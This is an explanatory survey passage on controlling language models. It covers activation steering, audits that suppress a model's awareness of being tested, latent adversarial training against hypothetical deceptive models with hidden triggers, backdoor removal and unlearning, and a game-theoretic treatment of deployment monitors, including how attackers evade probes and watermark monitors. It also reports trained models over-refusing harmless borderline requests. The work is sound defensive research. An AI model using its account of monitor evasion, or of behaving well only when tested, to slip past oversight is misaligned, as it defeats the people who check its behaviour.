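A direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. If a probe meant to detect cyberattacks has instead learned to detect computer code, removing its direction could make the model worse at programming without making it less willing to help an attacker. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *RoboIRS* with models that control robots. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish successful from failed attempts and used the classifiers' weights as steering directions. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.88 on validation attempts.

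Lei and colleagues had to find out by trial whether to push the activations toward those directions or away from them, switching sign when performance fell steadily as they increased the strength. If the directions caused failure, pushing away from them should always have helped. They suggest that a direction may represent some quality of which a robot can have too much on one task and too little on another. After they tuned the sign and strength for each task, the average success rate on 15 simulated tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. A good classifier was therefore not enough to determine which way to steer. A robotics team can try both signs in a simulator, but an overseer who wants to prevent rare sabotage has few examples to try them on.

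Later layers can also undo an edit, just as some seem to erase what earlier layers wrote, and a model that can produce the same behaviour in several ways may switch to another. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits at several depths. It looks for sparse-autoencoder features in successive layers that are active on the same inputs and write in similar directions, then adds a vector at each of those layers to keep the residual stream from reverting.

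The comparison covered nine methods on two models and four behaviours, with limits on how far the text could depart from ordinary fluency. For sycophancy, adding a vector at one layer gave no worthwhile reduction within those limits on either model. CircuitSteer was the only method to achieve at least a small reduction in all eight combinations of model and behaviour, but it was not always the strongest. On Llama, an older technique that edits selected attention heads reduced sycophancy by 0.356, compared with 0.156 for CircuitSteer, and did less damage to fluency. The results support editing in several places, but they don't show that later layers compensated for single edits, which might fail simply because they change too little.

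Each additional edit also changes what the later layers receive. If an overseer subtracts 2v at each of three layers, the total is 6v before counting the layers' responses. Saadatinia and colleagues found that when they dropped or reversed the requirement for similar directions, fluency collapsed on the hardest behaviours. Capping would be less prone to this build-up, because each layer would subtract only what was still above the limit.

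The damage also depends on where in the block the overseer intervenes. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, compared edits to the residual stream with edits to attention queries, which determine which information a head attends to. In their main test, models wrote a path through a map with walls, so a program could check whether each path was valid. Compared with query edits, edits to the residual stream changed activations in later layers 10 to 100 times as much. As the edits grew stronger, next-token probabilities moved further from normal, while the success rate improved less and less. Query edits achieved similar control with much less distortion.

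Editing an attention head's query changes only how the head weights its stored values. If those values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an edit might shift the weights from 90% and 10% to 30% and 70%, but the result is always a mixture of the two. An addition to the residual stream has no such limit and can produce (5, 5). Query edits therefore suit cases where the model is attending to the wrong information, but they can't supply information that isn't in the context. The query-editing method also writes a complete answer before it optimises the edit, so it would not help an overseer who has to act before the first word.

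An edit that pushes a model in the right direction can still damage its output if the edit is too strong. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered a Llama model towards asking seven kinds of question, such as those about evidence or alternatives. Stronger edits produced more questions of the intended kind, but beyond some point the writing deteriorated. That point came earlier for questions about causes and evidence. Morise suggests that the model seldom asks these on its own, so the edit has to push it further from its normal behaviour. If the same holds for safety, the edits an overseer most wants will do the most damage, because they make a model do something it almost never does.

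Morise also tested how long an edit lasts by adding a vector after block 16 at a single token. The effect was still visible in layers 20 to 31 of the same forward pass. Morise found little trace of it at the next token and concluded that steering has to be repeated throughout the answer. The conclusion is probably right in practice, but the next-token measurement is weaker evidence than it looks because Morise took it at layer 16. A change made after block 16 can reach that layer at the next token only through the word the model chose, so the test could have missed a lasting effect in later layers. The test does show that one changed word made little difference to the activations that followed.

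An overseer who repeats an edit at every token also repeats its side effects. Over a 2,000-token answer, the effects of even a small edit can accumulate, because each new token depends on the slightly altered text before it and on the altered keys and values from earlier tokens. Short tests with a choice between A and B, like Davaripour's, cannot reveal this accumulation.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

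Side effects matter less in an audit, where no user depends on the answer. Auditors can edit activations to test whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being evaluated. They find a direction associated with being tested, suppress it, and run the same evaluation again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 in this way to check their measure of evaluation awareness. To audit behaviour, auditors also count how often the model misbehaves with and without the edit.

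Suppose a model sabotages its task in 2 of 100 ordinary runs and in 12 of 100 with the direction suppressed. The increase could mean that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test, or that the edit made it more erratic overall. The auditor therefore repeats the test with random directions that disturb the model's output by the same amount. If sabotage again occurs in about 12 runs, the increase is no evidence about awareness. But if it occurs in only 2 or 3, something represented along the suppressed direction was preventing some of the sabotage.

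A direction found by comparing artificial scenarios with real ones could represent suspicion, fiction or the presence of an observer as well as awareness of a test. If an edit removes the model's suspicion, the model might follow a harmful instruction that it would have questioned even in real use. The auditor can compare several directions found from different examples, and can also rewrite the scenario to look more realistic without editing the activations. If both approaches raise the rate of sabotage, the case that the model was responding to the test is much stronger.

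If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. Its good behaviour may not depend on noticing the test, or the edit may have failed to remove the awareness because the model represents it elsewhere too. Auditors therefore need a measure of awareness that doesn't rely on the direction they suppressed. They could check the chain of thought for mentions of testing, but a model can stop mentioning the test and still behave differently because of it, and some models may notice the edit itself.

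The 12% is also not an estimate of how often the model would sabotage real work, because users will interact with the unedited model, in situations that differ from the evaluation in many other ways. The audit can show that a reassuring score of 2% depended partly on the model recognising the test, which would give developers good reason to stop relying on that score.

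## Training a model against an adversary that edits its activations

In latent adversarial training, an adversary edits a model's activations to make it misbehave, so that the model can learn to resist. This differs from steering a live answer, where the overseer wants to improve the answer. Latent adversarial training grew out of a thought experiment about misbehaviour that no test prompt could trigger.

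### A trigger that nobody can write down

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, the developer trains the model to behave well on them, and the cycle repeats. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example, credited to Paul Christiano, in which this search is bound to fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Suppose a deceptive model behaves perfectly until those primes appear in its input. The model can check a candidate pair with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to write the input, even if it understood exactly how the model worked. If somebody publishes the factors years later, the model may well encounter them in deployment.

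The example is contrived, but recognising a situation is often easier than producing it. Hubinger suggests that a model trained on a lot of web text could use the date as its trigger. A tester can type a false date into a prompt but can't include next year's news.

More testing helps against faults that occur at random. Suppose a model misbehaves with the same unknown probability at every step, and every value of that probability is initially equally likely. If the model has behaved acceptably for m steps, its chance of misbehaving at least once in the next n is n / (m + n + 1). After a million clean steps, that is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. Hubinger's calculation assumes that deployment looks exactly like training, which is false for a model designed to misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

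### Describing the input

Christiano's remedy, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe an input instead of supplying one. Christiano calls this description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be unacceptable. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable.

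Christiano wants pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. A good model should find it easy enough to behave acceptably on all of them, and the adversary should find it easy to pick out one that exposes a bad model. These conditions conflict. Looser descriptions make the adversary's job easier, but a description like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" already assumes the model would misbehave, so any model would fail on it. Christiano would forbid such descriptions. Hubinger would allow them and set the penalty to the chance that a fitting input turns up in use, multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves if it does. If a fitting input has a 10% chance of appearing and the model would certainly misbehave on it, the penalty is 0.1. A situation with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing adds almost nothing to the penalty, however badly the model would behave in it.

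The relaxation replaces one difficulty with another, because someone now has to estimate what a model would do with an input that nobody can run. Hubinger concludes that this requires an overseer who can see inside the model in considerable depth, and that the approach has little chance of working without such transparency. He sketches ways to achieve that transparency but offers no working method.

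### The Agent and the Surgeon

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed a version that a developer could actually run. The model in training is the Agent, and its adversary is the Surgeon. Each round has three steps:

1. The Agent processes an input x, producing a latent state s (its activations) and an output y(s).
2. The Surgeon sees x, s and y, and searches for a change δs that makes the output y(s + δs) score badly on the loss L.
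3. The developer updates the Agent's weights to reduce L(y(s + δs)), treating the Surgeon's change as fixed.

In the RSA-2048 case, some activation in the network must record whether the factors have appeared, so the Surgeon can flip it without factoring the number. The Agent then misbehaves during training, where the developer can correct it. Jermyn compares the edits to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent learns not to act on.

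The Surgeon can be a simple program that follows the gradient, pushing hardest on the activations that raise the loss most, or one that tries random changes and favours the damaging ones. Jermyn prefers something like a fuzzer, a program that feeds random data to software to find crashes. A sophisticated model acting as the Surgeon might be misaligned, and could use its edits to train the Agent towards its own ends.

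A commenter, Zeyu Qin, doubted that finding a good edit is easier than finding a bad input. Later experience supports Jermyn's view, at least on the amount of computation needed. Activations are continuous, so a program can follow the gradient directly, while tokens are discrete, so a search has to try substitutions. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this saving as the reason for moving the attack into the hidden layers. But an edit that takes little computation to find may not expose the same failures as a clever prompt.

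### How far the Surgeon may go

An unrestricted Surgeon always wins. If the goal is a model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer towards the tokens that spell it, and training cannot prevent this. Jermyn therefore proposes three limits. The Surgeon should not edit the last few layers. It should change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%. Each change should also be modest, so adding 5 to an activation might be fine but adding a billion would not.

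If the adversary's limits are too loose, the developer will notice, because the Agent keeps failing after every edit. Limits that are too tight are harder to spot, because the Agent passes every round, just as a safe Agent would.

One reader of *Latent Adversarial Training* raised this problem for RSA-2048. Suppose the activation that records the factors has to rise by 100 before the Agent misbehaves, and the Surgeon may add at most 5 to any activation. The Surgeon can't raise that activation enough directly, so it would have to find small changes to the many activations that feed into it, which could be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead and letting the Surgeon divide it among the activations as it likes. The total could be measured with the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the L2 norm (the ordinary length of the change). In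 a layer of 4,096 activations, an L2 limit of 10 allows a change of 10 to one activation, or about 0.16 to each.

The L2 version became the usual choice, but it only partly answers the objection. A budget of 10 still can't move a switch that needs 100, and a budget large enough to move it could also wreck good behaviour. Jermyn agreed that the cap should depend on the Agent's weights, and suggested using the largest activation the network could produce. With N neurons per layer and d layers, his rough worst case is Nᵈ. For a network 4,096 wide and 32 layers deep, that is more than 10¹¹⁵, which is too large to be a useful limit. His tighter estimate multiplies the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weights, but it also describes what the network could produce, which may be far more than the Surgeon needs.

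### The two loops

The experiments that followed express the game as one formula. Split the model into a part f, which turns the text x into activations, and a part g, which turns activations into an output. Let y be the good answer, θ the weights and ε the perturbation budget. The developer wants

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The inner loop searches for the δ that maximizes the loss. It holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each number in δ, and adjusts δ slightly to increase the loss. If δ is now longer than ε, the program shrinks it back to length ε. After several of these steps, the outer loop holds δ fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite δ.

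This version is untargeted, because the adversary only pushes the model away from the good answer. Casper and colleagues chose it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) to protect against failures that the developer has no examples of. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues used a targeted version, in which the adversary pushes the model towards a specific bad answer ỹ by choosing δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). When they compared the two on jailbreaks, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others. Targeted training requires the developer to know roughly what the bad answer looks like, though that answer need not be dangerous. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality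 Traits* (2026) uses statements from a personality questionnaire, with edits that push the model to agree with the undesirable ones.

A model trained only to refuse harmful requests under attack might learn to refuse everything. Developers therefore also train it normally on harmless prompts, or penalise it when its predictions on those prompts drift from the original model's. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent adversarial training to stop models leaking private information. Its loss has four terms, which reward a safe answer, penalise the leak under attack, preserve ordinary answers, and keep predictions close to the original model's. The inner loop takes 8 steps within a radius of 2.0, at four depths between roughly 20% and 90% of the network. Assogba and colleagues, who ran latent adversarial training as a comparison for their own method, used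 16 steps and a limit of 6.0.

### A safety margin

A model with two activations is enough to show what an adversary can do with a given budget. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever an unsafe score w · h is above zero, where h is the vector of activations and w = (3, 4). On one prompt, h is (−1, −1), so the score is −7 and the model behaves well. The adversary raises the score fastest by moving h in the direction of w.

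| Length of edit | Edit δ | Edited activation | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −7 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, −0.2) | −2 |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.2, 0.6) | +3 |

The general rule takes two lines. After an edit, the score is

w · (h + δ) = w · h + w · δ

and the last term equals ‖w‖‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. A cosine is at most 1, so an edit of length up to ε can add at most ε‖w‖. The model therefore withstands every permitted edit exactly when

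w · h < −ε‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score must be below −5 for a budget of 1 and below −10 for a budget of 2. The model's score is −7, so it passes at a budget of 1 and fails at a budget of 2. The shortest edit that brings the score to zero has length 7/5 = 1.4.

Training could fix this by moving h to (−2, −2). The score becomes −14, and the worst edit of length 2 raises it only to −4. But (−2, −2) is just the old activation doubled. A model could in principle withstand edits within a fixed budget just by making its activations larger, without otherwise changing how it represents the harmful request. Measuring the budget as a fraction of the activation's length, as Davaripour did for shutdown steering, would prevent this.

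In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper likens tests of this kind to the factor of safety in construction, where engineers might design a building to bear five times its maximum load. The comparison explains why to test a model against edits that no user can make. But engineers can work out the maximum load in tonnes, and nobody knows what length of edit corresponds to the worst prompt that users will write. The rule above is also exact only because the score is a weighted sum. In a real network, the edit passes through many more layers, and a gradient search finds a strong edit but not necessarily the strongest, so a model that survives 16 steps of search might fail after 100.

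### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version in 2024 on three problems where ordinary fine-tuning tends to hide a behaviour without removing it. They attacked the residual stream at several layers, usually four, and only at prompt positions. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results are early evidence.

For jailbreaks, they added latent attacks and similar attacks on the embeddings to refusal training. On Llama-3-8B, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training alone and 3.3% after the combined method. When the attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, the rate fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. The researchers warn that their automatic grader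 sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, and they still found prompts by hand that worked.

The method needed far less computation than R2D2, which searches for adversarial text. It took 9 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap between the method and R2D2 was smaller in GPU hours, about 36-fold. The side effects looked minor. Llama-3-8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

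The backdoor experiment most resembles the RSA-2048 case, because the training never used the trigger. Other researchers had built five models that turned harmful when a secret phrase appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned these models to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent attacks, and graded the replies with a reward model that scores safer answers higher. For one trigger, the score with the phrase present was −12.9 before fine-tuning, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after fine-tuning with latent attacks. The adversary had apparently reached the harmful behaviour without the phrase, as Jermyn hoped.

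The treatment did not completely remove every backdoor. The trigger phrase still made a considerable difference in the weakest case, where the treated model scored 3.9 without it and 0.0 with it. The researchers also knew that the hidden behaviour was harmful text and had examples of similar text to use as a target. Someone worried about an unknown act of sabotage would not have such a target.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The model started with 62.5% accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. One unlearning method lowered its accuracy to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks lowered it to 26.9%. The researchers then trained each version on the same two examples up to 20 times. The ordinary version recovered completely, to 63.0%, and the version trained with latent attacks reached 55.4%, so much of the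 supposedly deleted knowledge was still there. Across all their tests, this retraining restored 74.7% of the lost accuracy without latent attacks and 59.9% with them.

They report that the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size made a large difference, and that keeping the training stable took some care.

### An adversary without a target

If the adversary always pulls the model towards the same kind of harmful reply, the model may learn to resist only that kind. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of existing methods, because real jailbreaks lead models to comply in many ways, such as by playing a role, writing code or switching language.

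The adversary learns 64 directions at once, without a target harmful answer. It adds each direction to the activations at layer 10 and measures the resulting shift in the activations at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful prompts. These 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the adversary maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is higher when the shifts are large, consistent across prompts, and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only √2 ≈ 1.41 if they are identical, so a repeated shift adds less than a new one. The outer loop then trains the model to refuse harmful requests when any of the directions is added, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

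In one run, random starting directions produced harmful output 17% of the time, and two updates raised this to 72%. Different directions led to recognisably different behaviour, including role-play and code. One pass through the model handles all 64 directions, so finding each one takes about 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.85 for a targeted edit. However, this uses about 64 times as much memory for activations.

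The table compares the result with the original models, targeted training, and DAT, which had the lowest average harm score of the older defences. "Harm" is the average of the published scores for seven kinds of jailbreak, where lower is better. "Refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model turned down.

| Training | Qwen: harm | Qwen: refused | Llama: harm | Llama: refused | Mistral: harm | Mistral: refused |
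|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

The target-free method has the lowest harm score on all three models. On Llama, nearly three-quarters of its lead over DAT comes from one attack that disguises requests as code. That fits the explanation about variety, but it leaves only a small lead on the other six attacks.

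Targeted training made Llama refuse 38.4% of these borderline requests. In the 2024 experiments, a model of the same family and size had complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The implementations and the questions both differ, but how often a trained model refuses harmless questions evidently depends on how hard they are to tell from harmful ones. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) offers an explanation. Before training, the activations of requests that only look harmful tend to lie among those of harmless requests. Training moves them to a region between the harmless and the harmful, and the model starts to refuse them. Chen and colleagues reduced these refusals on two models but did not eliminate them, and they trained on other questions from the collection they tested on.

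Their evidence that variety is responsible is less decisive than they suggest. They found 512 directions, selected the 64 most dissimilar, and showed that training on those worked as well as training on all 512. But when they varied the number of directions in a separate test, the benefits also levelled off at about 64. So a random 64 might have worked just as well, and they don't report that comparison.

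Their settings also show that a budget means little by itself. The edits had a strength of 1.5 on Llama and Mistral but 15 on Qwen, where higher strengths made the attacks less effective and the trained model more likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues add that all methods of this type, including theirs, only add vectors to activations, so they explore straight lines out from ordinary activations, while real jailbreaks probably change activations in more complicated ways.

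### Robust, or only hard to attack

Training lowers the model's loss under the Surgeon's edits. The model can achieve this by no longer acting on the harmful signal, or by keeping the harmful behaviour in a form that the edits don't reach. A commenter, Jozdien, asked Jermyn in 2022 why the training would not make the Agent's internals more "encrypted".

Casper, who later worked on both of the 2024 papers, replied that it generally would not, because the Agent would have to know its own activations and manipulate them, which he thought would be difficult. That is a fair answer about a scheming Agent, but Jozdien had asked about models that are not actively deceptive, and gradient descent could produce the same result without the model knowing or manipulating its activations. Suppose the unsafe behaviour ignores every edit shorter than 3 and appears in full at 3.1. An adversary with a budget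 of 2 would find no gradient to follow, so the training would appear to have succeeded and nothing would push it further. The loss does not directly reward unreadable activations, as training on a detector's verdict might, but it does not rule them out.

Jermyn accepted that the pressure exists but hoped that training would find real robustness more easily. Jozdien replied that "encrypted" might only mean slightly beyond what the Surgeon can detect, so a weak Surgeon would miss a lot. Jermyn thought that a developer could always make the Surgeon stronger, and that the hard part was building one that is strong enough but that a good model can still beat. Jozdien was not convinced that a Surgeon small enough for people to understand could be that strong.

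The experiments partly support both views. Backdoored models became safer in the presence of a phrase that was absent from training, which is hard to explain if the adversary never reached the harmful behaviour. The unlearning results suggest the opposite, because two examples would not restore knowledge that was gone. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the training removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained a model against one targeted direction at a time and tested it on the full set of 512. It did better than a model with no adversarial training but remained fairly vulnerable, so resistance to one edit did not carry over fully to others.

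Studies disagree about how this training changes a model's activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless prompts became harder to separate, which would make probes less reliable. The calibration study found that jailbreak prompts became easier to tell from harmless ones. The two studies used different training attacks and different prompts, so both may be right. The refusal study also kept only the directions in which activations vary most, and a probe might still separate the prompts cleanly along another direction. In the same study, two components accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences between paired harmful and harmless prompts. This pattern is more concentrated than in the original model, so the training does not seem to have encrypted the distinction.

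A harder test would plant a behaviour whose mechanism the adversary's search is likely to miss. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a different defence, includes a backdoor of this kind. The model is trained so that, when the trigger is present, it produces a hateful reply through a different internal mechanism from the ordinary one. A targeted adversary that looks for any edit leading to the reply could find the ordinary mechanism instead. Training against that adversary would then teach the model to resist the ordinary mechanism and leave the backdoor's intact.

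### Whether the training comes too late

Jermyn expects early deception to consist of a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. A Surgeon present from the beginning could find the switch while a simple edit can still reveal the deception. Jermyn considers the game lost once the model has had time to arrange its internals so that no simple edit works, and he does not claim that the game could reform a model that already deceives its developers.

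This assumes that a model becomes slightly deceptive before it becomes very deceptive. One of Jermyn's readers suspected that more capable models might skip the early stage, and proposed training the Surgeon in step with the Agent. Jermyn liked the proposal. He guessed that sudden deception was more likely in a model assembled from pretrained parts than in one trained from scratch.

The backdoor results are mildly encouraging, since the training weakened existing hidden behaviour. But researchers had planted those backdoors, and the models did not act to protect them. Developers have also not followed Jermyn's advice to start early. The published experiments briefly fine-tune a finished model, for 1,024 steps in the backdoor study and 500 in the comparison by Assogba and colleagues. Any deception that arose in earlier training would have had the rest of that training to develop. Playing the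 game throughout pretraining would be the obvious answer, but few developers could afford it if it multiplied the cost by anything like the factor of nine measured for refusal training.

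## Games played while a model is in use

Once a model is in use, a person replaces programs like the Surgeon as the adversary. The developer sets the Surgeon's budget, but a person decides what to ask, how often to try and when to give up. The provider has to rely on whatever monitor it has already installed.

### The deployment game

The two main players in the deployment game are the provider, who chooses a monitor, a threshold and a response to alarms, and the attacker, who chooses prompts. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) defines a measurable version. The attacker sends prompts until the model gives a harmful response, then wins if the monitor misses that response and loses if the monitor flags it. The evasion rate is the share of harmful responses that the monitor misses at a fixed false positive rate.

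Holding the false positive rate constant stops the provider from winning by flagging everything. It also makes the game close to zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the players then compete only over detection. If the false positive rate can vary, the game is not zero-sum, because the provider loses something whenever it flags a harmless user and the attacker gains nothing from that.

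The measured game also ends after one harmful response, but real attackers may try again. If a monitor misses 45% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone with three accounts will get at least one harmful response past it with probability 1 − 0.55³ ≈ 83%. The provider gains more from a detection if it can keep the same person from coming back.

The players' knowledge matters as much as their abilities. Aremu and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. Their attacker knows the base model and the monitoring method, and can query the deployed model without limit, but never sees the monitor's verdicts. That last assumption is realistic only if the monitor works silently, because any refusal, pause or visible edit it triggers reveals something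 about its verdict. A provider can avoid this leak by only logging alarms, but then the harmful answer gets out, whereas intervening would prevent some of the harm.

The provider usually commits first, because it has to install the monitor before the attacks arrive. The attacker can then study the monitor and respond to it. The provider moves second only when it runs old transcripts through a newer monitor, which can find attacks that the old one missed. By then it is too late to stop the model's answers to those attacks, but the provider may still have time to close an account or train a better monitor.

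### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of attacks is an average over prompts that the attacker did not choose. Suppose a monitor catches 990 of 1,000 known attacks. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor can find the ten it misses and send only those. The monitor then catches none of that attacker's prompts, though it would still catch 99% of attacks picked at random from the thousand.

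Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker prepared it using the output of the monitor or of a stand-in for it. By this definition, someone who rewords a request after each refusal is adapting to the model but not to the monitor. If a monitor is public and always classifies the same text the same way, an attacker can run an exact copy, and any text that evades the copy will also evade the original. Researchers have shown that attackers can evade both text monitors and activation monitors.

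### Choosing a monitor at random

If the attacker benefits from knowing which monitor is in use, the provider can try to make its choice of monitor unpredictable. Suppose the provider has two monitors, and the attacker can prepare an attack against either one. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of attacks that each monitor catches.

| | Attacks prepared against A | Attacks prepared against B |
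|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 20% | 90% |
| Monitor B | 80% | 30% |

If the provider always uses A, the attacker prepares against A, and the provider catches 20%. If the provider always uses B, it catches 30%, so a fixed choice guarantees at most 30%. If the attacker had to commit first and the provider could see the choice, the provider would catch at least 80%, so moving second raises its guaranteed catch rate by 50 percentage points.

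Now let the provider use A with probability p and B otherwise, drawing again for each session. Its chances of catching the two kinds of attack are

against A: 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

against B: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

The first falls and the second rises as p increases, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal, which is 55% at p = 5/12. Knowing this probability doesn't help the attacker as long as the draw stays secret. The attacker can also keep the provider from doing better than 55% by preparing against each monitor half the time. Randomising therefore recovers half of what the provider lost by committing first.

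The gain from randomising depends on evasion not transferring from one monitor to the other. If every attack that gets past one monitor also gets past the other, A might catch 20% of either attack and B 30%. The provider should then always use B, and randomising gains nothing. Partial transfer can also remove most of the gain. Suppose the attacker can also prepare an attack against both monitors at once, which A catches 25% of the time and B 35%. The provider's best mixture then uses A one time in 14 and guarantees about 34%, so the gain from randomising falls from 25 points to 4. Two probes trained on the same examples may well have the same weaknesses, so a provider needs to measure transfer before it relies on randomisation.

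If the provider can run both monitors, flagging a session when either one fires is a better defence than choosing one monitor at random. It catches at least 80% of the attacks prepared against A and 90% of those prepared against B, however much the two monitors' misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the figures are 84% and 93%. Running both can never catch fewer attacks than a random choice, because the randomly chosen monitor would always be one of the two.

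Running more monitors catches more attacks, but it also takes more computation and raises more false alarms. Two monitors with false positive rates of 1% may together flag up to 2% of harmless sessions, and a provider that can tolerate only 1% has to raise its thresholds and catch fewer attacks. Probes take so little computation that saving it is a weak reason to run only one of two. Randomisation is more useful when the monitors are large language models or human reviewers, which are too expensive to use on everything, or when there are too many possible monitors to run them all.

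### A monitor with a secret key

Activation watermarking, the defence that Aremu and colleagues propose, belongs to the last group. A watermark is a hidden signal that only someone with the key can detect. The provider uses its key to draw a random direction w in the model's activations. It then fine-tunes the model so that the activations point towards w when a response violates the provider's policy, and away from w when it doesn't. For each token of a response, the monitor computes the cosine similarity

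c = (h · w) / (‖h‖‖w‖)

It averages these values and flags the response if the average exceeds a threshold. Later tokens get more weight because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. If we leave out the token weights, the training loss is KL − λc on harmful text and KL + λc on harmless text. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the watermark.

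An ordinary probe finds a direction that the model already has, so anyone who trains a second probe on the same model is likely to find a similar one. Training a probe can't reveal a random direction, and guessing is very unlikely to work because two random directions are nearly perpendicular. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, their cosine is typically about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with two text monitors and an ordinary probe trained on the same data. The table shows the share of harmful responses each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate, under one kind of automated attack prepared in two ways. The stand-in for the watermark monitor was the same kind of monitor with a different key.

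| Monitor | Attack prepared without a monitor | Attack prepared against a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, where watermarking's evasion rate is less than half that of the next-best monitor. But an attacker who can choose would use the ordinary attack against watermarking, which would then miss 68% of the harmful responses. If the attacker picks the better option in each row, the evasion rates are 90%, 88%, 93% and 68%, so watermarking still has the lowest rate by 20 points.

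The drop from 68% to 37% is also hard to explain. Aremu and colleagues attribute it to the key, because evading one random direction does not help much with evading another. That would make the stand-in useless to the attacker, but a useless stand-in should leave the evasion rate roughly unchanged. The two tests may have differed in some other way, such as in the prompts the search selected.

The 68% figure also shows that AUROC can be a poor measure of how well a monitor works in use. On the same attack, watermarking had the highest AUROC of the four monitors, at 0.90, but most of the harmful responses scored below a threshold that only 1% of harmless responses exceed.

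Like the invented game, the method depends on evasion not transferring, here from one key to another. Attacks that evaded one key also evaded a different one 24% to 59% of the time, with a mean of 37%. The researchers suspect that some responses produce a weak watermark whatever the key. This is plausible because every key is attached to the same training examples of harm, so a response that the model does not represent as harmful could evade them all.

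Aremu and colleagues then simulated a stronger attacker who kept only candidates that evaded four different keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 evaded all four, and 6 of those also evaded a fifth, which they report as a success rate of 0.6%. But the attacker filters in private, where a failure uses only computing time, so the provider would see only the 16 survivors. Its monitor would miss 37.5% of them (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). They found no sign that preparing against several keys helps the attacker. If some responses evade every key, however, passing four tests should select for them and raise the evasion rate on the fifth above 37%, and 16 cases are too few to show whether it does.

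Watermarking did well in other respects. It missed the fewest harmful responses on three of four kinds of fixed attack, and the model's scores on seven standard tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. A provider can also assign a separate direction to each policy. In a test with 20 fictional people whose secrets the model had memorised, the directions identified with 80% accuracy whose secret a response had disclosed, where chance would give 5%. The monitor for each person caught 80% of disclosures at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, but the researchers measured that rate on 11,900 negative examples, so it rests on about one false alarm.

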